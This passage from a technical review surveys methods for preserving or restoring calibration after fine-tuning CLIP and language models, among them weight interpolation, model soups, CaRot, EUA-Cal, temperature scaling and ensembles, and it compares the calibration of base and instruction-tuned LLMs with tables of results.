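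It is less clear that a developer needs a special method to correct this. If logits average like weights, halving the fine-tuned logits and then using $\alpha = 0.5$ gives

$$0.5\,z_0 + 0.25\,z_1 = 0.75\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\,z_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,z_1\right),$$

where $z_0$ and $z_1$ are the zero-shot and fine-tuned logits. The predictions are the same as with the original fine-tuned model and $\alpha = 1/3$, and only the confidence is different. A smaller $\alpha$ should then bring much of the same benefit. In the results of Wortsman and colleagues for ViT-L/14, however, the best $\alpha$ improved shifted accuracy by only half a point over 0.5. Either that model suffered less from the imbalance than the ViT-B/16, or the real networks depart from the approximation in a way that matters.

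The experiments with BANG measured success by accuracy. Averaging with a less confident model should make the result less confident and therefore better calibrated, but the gains in accuracy don't show that it does.

### Shrinking some layers more than others

WiSE-FT shrinks the fine-tuning change by the same proportion in every layer. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, propose shrinking it more in the early layers, which detect general features, than in the late ones, which are more specific to the task. For layer $\ell$ of $L$, they multiply the change by

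$$\lambda^{(\ell)} = a + b\,\frac{\ell - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With $a = b = 0.5$, the first layer keeps half of its change and the last layer keeps all of it.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on each of eight tasks and measuring accuracy on the other seven. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the chosen task from 48.3% to 90.5% but lowered it on the others from 48.3% to 38.0%. Shrinking the changes to the early layers brought accuracy on the other tasks back to 48.0% and lowered it on the chosen task by only 0.2 points. They also took 70 models fine-tuned on ImageNet and applied the method before interpolating, which gave a better trade-off between ImageNet and the five shifts than WiSE-FT alone.

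It is hard to predict how this method would affect calibration. It preserves accuracy on unfamiliar data, which helps. But it keeps nearly all of the change from fine-tuning in the last layers, just before the logits. If the extra confidence arises there, uniform interpolation would remove more of it.

### Why model soups do not improve calibration

Weight averaging does not always improve calibration. One counterexample is the model soup, a closely related method that averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, leaving out the pretrained model. A developer who has trained many versions to find good settings can average some of them instead of keeping only the best.

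Soups improve accuracy. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. They built a "greedy" soup by starting with the most accurate model and adding others only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. The resulting soup of five models correctly classified 81.0% of ImageNet images and 50.8% of shifted images, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single model.

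"Model soups" tested calibration by averaging the weights of 20 models trained with identical settings but different random seeds. The averaged model was more accurate than the individual models but not better calibrated. Averaging the outputs of the same 20 models improved both accuracy and calibration, but it requires running all 20.

The contrast with WiSE-FT follows from what each kind of average cancels. Write the weights of fine-tuned model $i$ as

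$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \mu + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the change that all the runs have in common and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part peculiar to one run. In a soup of many models, the $\varepsilon_i$ largely cancel out, but $\mu$ stays at full strength. Cross-entropy training pushes every run towards larger logits, so much of the extra confidence presumably belongs to $\mu$. Interpolation with the zero-shot model gives $\theta_0 + \alpha\mu + \alpha\varepsilon_i$, which shrinks the common change as well.

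A soup averages models that are all overconfident for the same reason, while WiSE-FT includes the zero-shot model, which doesn't have that fault. This explanation fits the results, but the soup experiment did not test it by including the zero-shot model in an average. It implies that interpolation will do little for calibration if the pretrained model is itself badly calibrated, as some zero-shot CLIP models are before temperature scaling.

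The two methods can be combined, because a soup is a set of fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues averaged their soups with the pretrained weights, which further improved accuracy on shifted data. If the explanation above is right, this second average is also the step that would improve calibration.

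## Other ways to keep or restore calibration

Weight interpolation undoes part of what fine-tuning did to a model. A developer can instead limit the loss of calibration during fine-tuning by keeping the model close to a slower-moving copy of itself. One such method brought fine-tuned CLIP close to the zero-shot model's calibration on the five ImageNet shifts. A developer can also leave the weights alone and correct the outputs afterwards. This takes less compute, but it often improves calibration under shift but worsens it in-distribution.

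### How CaRot works

Oh and colleagues call their method CaRot, short for calibrated robust fine-tuning. It starts from FLYP, which turns labels into captions and trains both of CLIP's encoders with the contrastive loss from pretraining. CaRot adds two terms to that loss:

$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.2\,\lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2 + 1.5\,L_{\text{SD}}$$

The first addition is a penalty on $W$, the projection matrix that produces the final image embedding. The penalty is zero when the columns of $W$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Keeping $W$ near that state discourages the embedding's features from duplicating one another.

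The second addition is self-distillation. CaRot keeps a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose weights $\psi$ are a moving average of the weights $\theta$ of the model in training (the student). Every 500 steps the teacher moves a little towards the student:

$$\psi \leftarrow m\,\psi + (1-m)\,\theta,$$

where $m$ rises to 0.9 early in training. In each batch, both models compute how well every image matches every caption, and a softmax turns the matches into probabilities. $L_{\text{SD}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

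The effect on confidence follows from the weights of the terms. For one image, let $q_j$ be the student's probability for caption $j$, $\tilde{p}_j$ the teacher's, and $i$ the right caption. Apart from a constant, the contrastive and distillation terms add up to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log q_i - 1.5\sum_j \tilde{p}_j \log q_j,$$

which is lowest when the student's probabilities are one quarter label and three quarters teacher. If the teacher gives the right caption 0.8, the student's target is 0.85, whereas the contrastive loss alone would push it towards 1.

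Once the teacher reaches 0.85, the target rises to 0.89, and so on. Self-distillation therefore slows the growth of confidence but doesn't cap it. It also doesn't keep the student close to zero-shot CLIP for long. The teacher is updated 50 times over about 25,000 training steps, which reduces the pretrained weights' share of the average to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. Late in training, the teacher is roughly the student from two epochs earlier.

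### The bound behind it

Oh and colleagues derived the two additions from a bound on calibration error under shift. For a classifier $h$ with two classes, it has the form

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{in}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling term}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared difference between the classifier's output and that of a calibrated predictor, and $d$ is the number of features. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' in-distribution covariance matrix, with each feature scaled to variance 1. $\Delta$ is the lowest total error any single classifier could reach on both kinds of data. The sampling term shrinks as the training set grows. The same right-hand side also bounds a combination of classification error and the sharpness of the predictions.

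A small $\sigma_{\min}$ means that some features are nearly redundant. With two uncorrelated features, both singular values are 1 and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the singular values are 1.9 and 0.1, and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ grows to 20. Oh and colleagues use the orthogonality penalty to raise $\sigma_{\min}$ and self-distillation to lower $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$.

The proof needs several assumptions:

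- The rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, and each feature on its own has the same distribution in both datasets, so only the combinations of features change.
- The classifier's output is a sum of functions of single features.
- Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution.

Real shifts fit these assumptions only loosely. A feature that responds to colour will have a different distribution on black-and-white sketches, which breaks the first assumption. A linear head computes its logits as a sum over features, but the softmax that follows is not a sum. Oh and colleagues defend the normality assumption by pointing out that it holds for infinitely wide networks, but they acknowledge that it is not guaranteed for real ones.

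A more basic problem is that the inequality would hold for any classifier, however badly calibrated. The error on the left can't exceed 1, because it compares numbers between 0 and 1. The scaled covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its singular values average 1 and the smallest can't exceed 1. The term $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is therefore at least $d$, which is 512 for the image embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/16.

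Oh and colleagues concede that the bound looks loose and rely on experiments to support it. Across 111 small networks trained on synthetic data, an average of in-distribution ECE and $1/\sigma_{\min}$ correlated strongly with ECE under shift. This correlation makes it reasonable to try to improve both quantities, but it doesn't guarantee that doing so will work for CLIP.

### What CaRot achieves, and which part does the work

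Fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with CaRot gave an average ECE of 0.079 on the five shifted test sets, compared with 0.074 for the zero-shot model and 0.219 after standard fine-tuning. CaRot also improved on the zero-shot model's accuracy, by about four points to 62.6% on the shifted sets and by almost 15 points to 83.1% on ImageNet. The CaRot model was better calibrated than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, but worse on the other three shifted sets.

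The result depends on the encoder. With ViT-L/14, CaRot's ECE again nearly matched the zero-shot model's (0.074 against 0.071). With ResNet-50, its ECE was 0.171, lower than FLYP's 0.213 but well above the zero-shot model's 0.096.

Oh and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 with each part of CaRot switched on or off:

| Main loss | Orthogonality penalty | Self-distillation | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, five shifts | ECE, five shifts |
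|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no | no | 0.088 | 0.575 | 0.219 |
| Cross-entropy | yes | no | 0.087 | 0.591 | 0.205 |
| Cross-entropy | no | yes | 0.060 | 0.607 | 0.170 |
| Contrastive | no | no | 0.064 | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| Contrastive | yes | no | 0.065 | 0.595 | 0.180 |
| Contrastive | no | yes | 0.052 | 0.623 | 0.077 |
| Contrastive | yes | yes | 0.047 | 0.626 | 0.079 |

Self-distillation accounts for nearly all of CaRot's improvement in calibration. Adding it to the contrastive loss lowers the shifted ECE from 0.184 to 0.077, and adding the orthogonality penalty then changes almost nothing. Self-distillation helps less than half as much with cross-entropy, and it isn't clear from the experiment why. Accuracy rose by only three points, so most of the gain comes from lower confidence. If FLYP is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on the shifted sets is 0.778, while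 CaRot's is at most 0.705.

The strength of self-distillation matters too, and here the results sit awkwardly with the theory:

| Weight of self-distillation | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.138 |
| 1.0 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.079 |
| 2.0 | 0.063 | 0.078 |

The first and last models have almost the same ECE on ImageNet, but the last has less than half the first's ECE under shift. Better in-distribution calibration therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement. At the higher weights the model is probably underconfident on ImageNet, which would offset some of the overconfidence that a shift adds. Temperature scaling on ImageNet supports this explanation. It raised CaRot's ECE under shift from 0.079 to 0.093, as it would if the fitted temperature were below 1. A developer who chose the weight by ECE on ImageNet would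 have picked a weight of 1.0 and gotten an ECE of 0.100 under shift.

CaRot also outperformed label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. With the same contrastive loss and penalty, label smoothing gave an ECE of 0.126 under distribution shift. The teacher's probabilities vary by image, so they can soften the target more for a hard image than for an easy one.

### Freezing an early copy

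A teacher model that is updated during training eventually becomes overconfident along with the student. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a frozen teacher instead. Their method, EUA-Cal, builds on the observation that calibration error on validation data is often lowest early in training, then rises while accuracy barely improves. They save the model from an early epoch selected on validation data, then train with cross-entropy and two penalties. One penalty keeps the predictions close to those of the saved model. The other keeps them close to probabilities computed from each example's distance to each class average in the saved model's feature space.

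A frozen copy sets a ceiling on the model's target confidence. If both early sources assign the right answer a probability of 0.8 and each penalty has a weight of 0.3, the top of the recommended range, the target stays at 0.925 however long training lasts.

Xie and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama3-8B. They fine-tuned it on the easy part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and evaluated it on three other question sets.

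| Test questions | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, EUA-Cal | ECE, standard | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, hard part | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.721 | 0.731 | 0.254 | 0.125 |

ECE fell by about half or more on each set, but accuracy on the first fell by two points. The reduction in ECE depends on the age of the copy. In a separate in-distribution test on the hard part of ARC, ECE was 0.172 with standard fine-tuning, 0.036 with an early copy, and 0.097 with a later, more accurate copy. Xie and colleagues did not compare EUA-Cal with CaRot, or with Llama3-8B before fine-tuning.

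### Fitting a temperature with unrelated images

Developers can still change a finished model's temperature, but it is hard to find the right one without shifted data. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) illustrates this with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on broad classes, such as kinds of animal. On an ImageNet task with 25 classes, a temperature fitted on familiar subtypes gave an ECE of 0.014 on those subtypes and 0.178 on unfamiliar subtypes of the same classes. A temperature fitted on the unfamiliar subtypes closed most of the gap, but developers could not have known that temperature in advance.

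Roschewitz and colleagues enlarge the held-out set by about 10% with texture photographs, each labeled with equal probability for every class. Adding them raises the temperature without any shifted data.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with a simplified model that has the same confidence on every image. Suppose it is right on 80% of the held-out images, so ordinary temperature scaling sets its confidence to 0.80. With two classes, each texture image puts half its label on the predicted class, and the best confidence becomes

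$$\frac{0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.5}{1.1} = 0.77.$$

If accuracy under shift is 60%, the gap between confidence and accuracy under shift narrows from 0.20 to 0.17, and a gap of 0.03 opens on in-distribution data. With 100 classes and equal logits for every class but the predicted one, confidence drops to 0.73, so the shifted gap narrows to 0.13 and the in-distribution gap widens to 0.07. In this model, the in-distribution gap widens by as much as the shifted gap narrows.

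The trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found largely follows this pattern, and it appeared in both fine-tuned pretrained encoders and networks trained from scratch. For the fine-tuned encoders, temperature scaling with unrelated images gave the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration on six of the eight datasets. The textures helped on both mammograms and animal photographs.

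They did not invent the approach. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, used unrelated images to fit a separate temperature for each input. Their calibrator computes the energy of the logits,

$$F(z) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

and compares it with the energies of correctly classified images on the one hand, and of misclassified and unrelated images on the other. An input that looks more like the second group gets a higher temperature. This could in principle avoid the trade-off, because easy images would keep their confidence. But when Roschewitz and colleagues gave the simpler calibrators the same unrelated images, they found no significant difference between them and the energy method. The extra data mattered more than the formula.

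The 10% figure needs some caution because Roschewitz and colleagues arrived at it by comparing amounts on the shifted test sets themselves, and the best amount varied between datasets. A developer with no shifted data can't repeat that comparison.

Changing the classifier on top of the encoder can involve the same trade-off. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the linear classifier on their satellite encoders with a Gaussian process, a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy simulated cloud but tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

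### Averaging the outputs of several models

An ensemble has to run several models on every image. Averaging their probabilities lowers confidence where the models disagree and leaves it about the same where they agree. For example, if three models each have confidence 0.9 in a two-class task and one of them picks the other class, the average confidence is 0.63. Confidence therefore falls mainly on doubtful images, as it does with weight interpolation.

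Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combine two deliberately different models. The standard model is more accurate in-distribution, and the robust model is usually more accurate under shift. For ImageNet they pair fine-tuned CLIP with zero-shot CLIP. The procedure has two steps:

1. Give each model the temperature at which its mean confidence on held-out in-distribution data equals its accuracy.
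2. Average the two models' probabilities.

The first step keeps a model with much larger logits from dominating, as can happen in weight interpolation. This step also has a theoretical justification. If two calibrated models make independent errors given the true class, and the classes are equally common, the best way to combine them is to multiply their probabilities, which amounts to adding their logits. In practice, Kumar and colleagues found averaging the probabilities slightly more reliable under shift.

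Over 11 natural shifts, accuracy on shifted data averaged 74.5% for the ensemble, 72.3% for the robust model and 65.2% for the standard one. The ensemble also had the highest in-distribution accuracy, at 90.3%. Across a wider group of 14 datasets, skipping the calibration step lowered the ensemble's accuracy on shifted data from 74.7% to 73.1%, and choosing the ensemble weights by in-distribution accuracy lowered it to 72.1%.

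The method fails when a feature that predicted the right label in training points to the wrong one at test time. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds mostly appear over water in training, and the hardest test images show them over land. The standard model then favours the wrong answer, and the ensemble is less accurate than the robust model alone.

Kumar and colleagues report calibration error for the two models but not for the ensemble. Some of it can be worked out, because the confidence of an average can never exceed the average of the confidences. For the CLIP pair this gives:

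| Model | Accuracy, ImageNet | Confidence, ImageNet | Accuracy, sketches | Confidence, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.405 | 0.506 |
| Zero-shot | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.482 | 0.532 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | at most 0.751 | at least 0.482 | at most 0.519 |

On sketches, the ensemble's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by at most 0.037, compared with 0.101 for the fine-tuned model. On ImageNet, the ensemble's mean confidence is at least 0.069 below its accuracy, so its ECE is at least 0.069, even though each model was almost perfectly calibrated before they were combined.

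This helps explain a result from Roschewitz and colleagues, who built ensembles of three models. Calibrating the members before averaging gave lower ECE under shift, while calibrating the ensemble after averaging gave lower ECE in-distribution. Fitting a temperature to the finished ensemble removes its underconfidence on in-distribution data, but that underconfidence would have offset some of the overconfidence under shift.

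Calibrating with unrelated images helped single models but often worsened the calibration of ensembles, both in-distribution and under shift. This is probably because averaging already lowers confidence, and a higher temperature then lowers it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend applying temperature scaling to each member without the unrelated images, then averaging. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained encoders calibrated this way had the best calibration in their study.

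### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what they require from the developer. The table includes two methods covered in earlier sections, WiSE-FT and rescaling to the zero-shot logit range.

| Method | Retraining | Data beyond the training set | Models run per image | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRot | Yes | None | 1 | Yes |
| EUA-Cal | Yes | Validation set to choose the early copy | 1 | Yes |
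| WiSE-FT | No | None if α is fixed at 0.5 | 1 | Yes, before and after fine-tuning |
| Temperature with unrelated images | No | Labelled held-out images and unrelated ones | 1 | No, logits are enough |
| Calibrated ensemble | No, if the models exist | Labelled held-out images | 2 or more | No, logits are enough |
| Zero-shot logit range | No | None | 2 | No, logits are enough |

For a developer about to fine-tune CLIP on everyday photographs, CaRot has the strongest results, and it needs no extra compute when the model runs. Combining it with WiSE-FT raised its accuracy on the shifted sets to 63.8% and left its ECE at 0.079. A developer who can only see a model's logits is limited to the last three rows. Of those, an ensemble is the better choice if there is enough compute to run several models per image. Otherwise, a temperature fitted with unrelated images is better.

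The choice between CaRot and an ensemble is harder because the evidence comes from different tasks. Oh and colleagues tested CaRot only on ImageNet and its variants, where zero-shot CLIP is already a good classifier. Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles on medical scans and wildlife photographs as well, but didn't test CaRot. CaRot's advantage might be much smaller on a task such as grading eye disease, where a developer can't count on good zero-shot predictions and CaRot's teacher would start from poor ones.

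## Pretrained language models before and after fine-tuning

Post-training also makes language models overconfident, and in some current models the effect is far larger than in CLIP. On one set of exam-style questions, it raises the ECE of a widely used model from 0.02 to 0.53. There is less evidence on shifted text, because studies that compare a language model before and after post-training rarely test it on shifted data.

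### How a language model classifies text

BERT and its successor RoBERTa learn to fill in masked words during pretraining. To turn either into a classifier, a developer adds a classification layer with random initial weights and fine-tunes the whole network on labelled examples. Before fine-tuning, the new layer's predictions are arbitrary, so these models have no zero-shot classifier comparable to CLIP's.

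Generative models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They need no extra layer. The developer writes a question with lettered options into the prompt and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability goes to other tokens, so the developer divides by the total for the options:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{P(\text{option } k)}{\sum_j P(\text{option } j)}$$

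If a model assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 to A, B, C and D, its answer is A, with confidence 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. This calculation works on a generative model that hasn't been fine-tuned, so researchers can compare the model's calibration before and after fine-tuning.

### BERT and RoBERTa against models without pretraining

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, with 110 million parameters each, on three tasks. They also trained two older networks, DA (0.4 million parameters) and ESIM (4 million), which had no pretraining apart from a ready-made set of word vectors. Each task has an ordinary and a shifted test set:

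- **Inference.** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It trains on the SNLI collection, and the shifted set, MNLI, covers other genres of text.
- **Paraphrase.** The model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. The shifted set, TwitterPPDB, has pairs of tweets.
- **Common sense.** The model picks the most plausible of four continuations. It trains on SWAG, and the shifted set, HellaSWAG, exploits known weaknesses of pretrained models, much as ImageNet-A does for ResNets.

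| Task | Model | Accuracy, in-distribution | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, in-distribution | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | DA | 0.846 | 0.571 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| Inference | ESIM | 0.883 | 0.609 | 0.013 | 0.128 |
| Inference | BERT | 0.900 | 0.735 | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| Inference | RoBERTa | 0.912 | 0.788 | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| Paraphrase | DA | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.034 | 0.098 |
| Paraphrase | ESIM | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
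| Paraphrase | BERT | 0.903 | 0.876 | 0.027 | 0.085 |
| Paraphrase | RoBERTa | 0.911 | 0.867 | 0.023 | 0.096 |
| Common sense | DA | 0.468 | 0.325 | 0.060 | 0.404 |
| Common sense | ESIM | 0.521 | 0.321 | 0.070 | 0.196 |
| Common sense | BERT | 0.794 | 0.345 | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| Common sense | RoBERTa | 0.825 | 0.417 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

The pretrained models were better calibrated on two of the three shifted sets. On MNLI, RoBERTa's mean confidence was higher than ESIM's (at least 0.75 against at most 0.74), so its lower ECE came from being 18 percentage points more accurate. On HellaSWAG, BERT's ECE was 0.070 lower than ESIM's, but it was only 2.4 points more accurate, so most of the improvement probably came from lower confidence. On the tweets, pretraining brought no clear benefit. The pretrained models were also far larger and had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate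 the effect of pretraining.

As with images, temperature scaling worked less well under distribution shift. A temperature fitted on in-distribution data reduced RoBERTa's ECE to below 0.01 on all three in-distribution test sets, but only from 0.119 to 0.112 on HellaSWAG. The best temperature was 1.10 for SWAG and 2.77 for HellaSWAG. Label smoothing lowered the ECE on HellaSWAG to 0.021 but raised it on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.088.

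### What RoBERTa loses in fine-tuning

RoBERTa can't do these tasks before fine-tuning, but it can predict masked words. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, used masked-word prediction to measure the pretrained model's calibration on text from seven datasets. With 15% of the tokens masked, as in pretraining, its ECE ranged from 0.027 to 0.075. With half of them masked, it ranged from 0.043 to 0.101. The pretrained model therefore stayed fairly well calibrated on unfamiliar text, even with half of the tokens masked.

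They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Quora questions and tracked its confidence during training. Mean confidence rose on the Quora questions, the tweets and Wikipedia text, which is unrelated to the task. It was highest on the Wikipedia text, where it approached 1 after three epochs.

He and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had overwritten useful features, and they tested several ways of protecting them. Some methods freeze the pretrained weights and train small added parts. Others pull the weights back towards their original values. Their own method keeps up the masked-word task during fine-tuning and minimises

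$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha_{\text{mask}} \sum_{i \in M} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^0_i \,\|\, p_i\bigr) + \beta\,\lVert f(x) \rVert,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $M$ is the set of masked positions, $p^0_i$ and $p_i$ are the pretrained and current models' probabilities for the word at position $i$, and $f(x)$ is the model's internal representation of the text. The Kullback–Leibler term penalises the model for forgetting how it used to fill in words.

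The feature-preserving methods were better calibrated than full fine-tuning, especially on shifted data, and the joint method had the lowest ECE on all three tasks. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because the joint method also uses label smoothing, and the last term of its loss limits the size of the representation, which tends to keep the logits small. Either could lower confidence without preserving any features. Good calibration on masked words also doesn't guarantee good calibration on paraphrases, so this isn't a true before-and-after comparison.

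### Instruction tuning

Developers usually train a generative model further so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, call all such training instruction tuning, whether it uses written examples or reinforcement learning. They compared the released base (pretrained) and instruction-tuned versions of several models. These are their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten answer options:

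| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.279 | 0.298 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.424 | 0.398 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.494 | 0.478 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.287 | 0.281 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.321 | 0.328 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.436 | 0.431 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
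| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.327 | 0.377 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy rose slightly in some models and fell slightly in others, while ECE rose in every model. For Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell by about 2.5 points and ECE rose by 0.51, so higher confidence accounts for about 95% of the increase in ECE. The same thing happened on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Instruction tuning raised the Gemma models' mean confidence on GPQA from around 40% to over 90%, although the 12B model still answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

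Part of the increase in calibration error after instruction tuning may come from the prompt format. Instruction-tuned models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models on MMLU, an older four-option question set. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. Tuning therefore caused more than four fifths of the increase, and the template caused the rest.

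These figures aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated ECE from the probability of every option, not just the chosen one. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, always with confidence 0.9, and is right 70% of the time. Its ordinary ECE is 0.2. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally and are equally often right, its ECE over all four options is 0.1.

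The study also found an effect the researchers call ownership bias. When they showed a model an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, the model gave higher confidence if the answer was in the assistant's turn than if it was in the user's turn. The average difference was 0.16 to 0.27, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer into the user's turn improved calibration without training, though it would presumably worsen calibration in a model that was already underconfident.

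### Why the type of tuning matters

Cross-entropy rewards probabilities that match how often each answer is right, at least until the model fits its training labels so closely that growing logits take over. Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. Suppose that for a certain kind of question answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model gives A with probability $p$. The expected cross-entropy is

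$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each right answer, its expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. It should then always answer A, with confidence 1 and an accuracy of 70%.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a similar argument and test it on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. They trained the model on data from seven tasks in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method) and DPO (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers). Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable.

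By contrast, supervised fine-tuning raised ECE in the CLIP results. The difference may arise because zero-shot CLIP started out fairly well calibrated, whereas Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning and started out overconfident. Xie, Liu and Yao also tested Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks it had trained on. Fitting a model to the frequencies in its training data should help calibration on similar data but may not help on shifted data.

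*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a larger survey, found that fine-tuning did not consistently make confidence scores better or worse. It fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, and computed 12 confidence scores before and after. Of the 216 combinations, 112 got worse and 104 got better. But the survey measured how well a score ranks good outputs above bad ones. Doubling all of a model's logits in a two-option task would not change that ranking, so a model could become much more overconfident without changing the result.

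The even split may also be partly an artifact. Two of the scores are average token probability, which is high when a model is confident, and average token entropy, which is low when a model is confident, so they should improve or worsen together. But in the paper's results, their figures have opposite signs and nearly the same size for all 18 pairs of model and task. This would happen if nobody had reversed the entropy scores before the comparison, so that an improvement in one score counted as a decline in the other.

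### Merging the base and tuned models

Hu and colleagues also tried the language-model equivalent of WiSE-FT, averaging the weights of the base and instruction-tuned versions. Their main results use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but ordinary averaging gave almost the same results. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B, where α is again the share of the tuned model. The safety score comes from ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, and higher is safer.

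| α | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | ECE, MMLU-Pro | Instruction following | Hard mathematics | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.424 | 0.024 | 0.194 | 0.163 | 0.432 |
| 0.3 | 0.441 | 0.173 | 0.355 | 0.324 | 0.432 |
| 0.5 | 0.441 | 0.265 | 0.475 | 0.430 | 0.433 |
| 0.7 | 0.432 | 0.352 | 0.555 | 0.485 | 0.546 |
| 0.9 | 0.414 | 0.430 | 0.762 | 0.551 | 0.582 |
| 1 (tuned) | 0.398 | 0.533 | 0.771 | 0.558 | 0.864 |

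At α = 0.5, the merged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either the base model or the tuned model, and had half the tuned model's ECE. It was more than four points more accurate than the tuned model for the 12B and 27B Gemma, with smaller gains for smaller models. As with CLIP, calibration improved roughly in proportion to the base model's share of the merge. Choosing at random between the base and tuned models for each question would give an ECE of at most 0.279, compared with 0.265 for the merged model.

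Llama-3.1-8B recovered much more of its calibration:

| Test | α | Accuracy: base, tuned, merged | ECE: base, tuned, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (23 hard reasoning tasks) | 0.9 | 0.465, 0.507, 0.510 | 0.025, 0.198, 0.074 |
| GPQA | 0.7 | 0.315, 0.291, 0.330 | 0.058, 0.320, 0.065 |

On GPQA, merging removed nearly all the calibration error that tuning had added. The small accuracy gains are less certain because they come from the best of several merging coefficients tried on the same questions.

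For the larger models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA was highest when the coefficient α was around 0.4 to 0.5, and Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default. That default suits multiple-choice questions better than chatbots. At 0.5, Gemma-3-12B lost half of the instruction-following ability it had gained from tuning, and much of its skill at mathematics. Llama's instruction-following score fell from 0.730 to 0.392 even at α = 0.9.

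The loss of safety is even sharper. At α = 0.9, Gemma-3-12B had recovered only a fifth of its lost calibration but had lost about two thirds of its improvement on ToxiGen. At α = 0.5, none of that improvement remained. Hu and colleagues reply that a merged model is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures don't quite support this for Qwen2.5-7B, whose merged versions scored 0.578 to 0.593 on ToxiGen, against 0.603 for the base model. In any case, chatbot users would compare a merged model with the tuned one. Temperature scaling needs some labelled questions, but it doesn't change any of these abilities.

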